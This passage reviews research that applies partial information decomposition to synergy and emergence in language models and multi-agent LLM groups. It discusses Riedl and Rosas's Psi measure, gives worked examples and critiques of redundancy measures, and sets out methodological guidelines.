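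Supervised fine-tuning may have shown no difference for several reasons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs the synergistic core. The two experiments also used different training data. The reinforcement-learning runs used problems from the same benchmark for training and testing, so a test on a different kind of problem would be better evidence about generalisation.

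### Emergence as synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence should rest on information decomposition, and the language-model study is one of their main examples. Researchers use "synergy" for interactions between attention heads, for the advantage of a group of AI agents over a single one, and for people doing better with an AI system than without it. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a shared definition, nobody can compare such claims or dispute them properly. By their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

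They describe three tests. One is the pairwise test of two units' synergy about their joint future. Another asks whether some property $V$ of the whole system, such as a group's average opinion, has information about the future that is unique compared with the parts. The most practical test calculates

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+\ell}),$$

where $\ell$ is the time between measurements. A positive value means that the property predicts its own future better than all the parts do when their separate contributions are added up. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information more than once. For three agents that all keep the same bit, with $V$ equal to that bit, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2.

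A positive Ψ doesn't require the parts to interact. Suppose two agents never communicate, each holds an independent fair bit that never changes, and $V$ is the sum of the bits. The current sum provides 1.5 bits of information about the next sum, and each agent alone provides 0.5 bits, so Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. This is real synergy in the PID sense, since one agent's bit doesn't determine the sum, but it comes from the choice of $V$. The pairwise test also gives 1 bit of synergy between these agents under MMI.

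This matters for Riedl and Rosas's second example, an experiment in which ten language-model agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Both the pairwise test and Ψ were significantly positive, with the group's error as $V$. The robustness checks included a null model for agents' consistency over time, which may remove some of the effect that unrelated agents would produce. The checks also included a second redundancy measure, but the two measures, $I_{\min}$ and MMI, have the same flaw when units are unrelated.

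The interaction between redundancy and synergy predicted performance in that experiment, though neither did alone. Riedl and Rosas conclude that groups need both a shared goal and complementary roles.

They anticipate the objection that simpler measures would do. They agree that ordinary mutual information and O-information are useful, but argue that PID supplies the vocabulary for describing what those measures capture. This claim is more modest than the claim that a particular redundancy measure can detect emergence, and it is easier to defend.

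Riedl and Rosas also sort claims about synergy into five ascending levels: detecting it, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and making predictions from it. They place the reinforcement-learning experiments at the fourth level, control, and call the synergistic core "causally necessary" for tasks that need integration. Not controlling for layer weakens both claims.

Their guidelines recommend several checks that would help settle the matter, including a second redundancy measure, a test on systems with known atoms, at least one other time step, and a null model suited to time series. One of the known systems should have only unique information, because MMI and BROJA give different results in that case. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested both attention heads and experts, as the guidelines suggest for the choice of units, but their paper reports none of the other checks.
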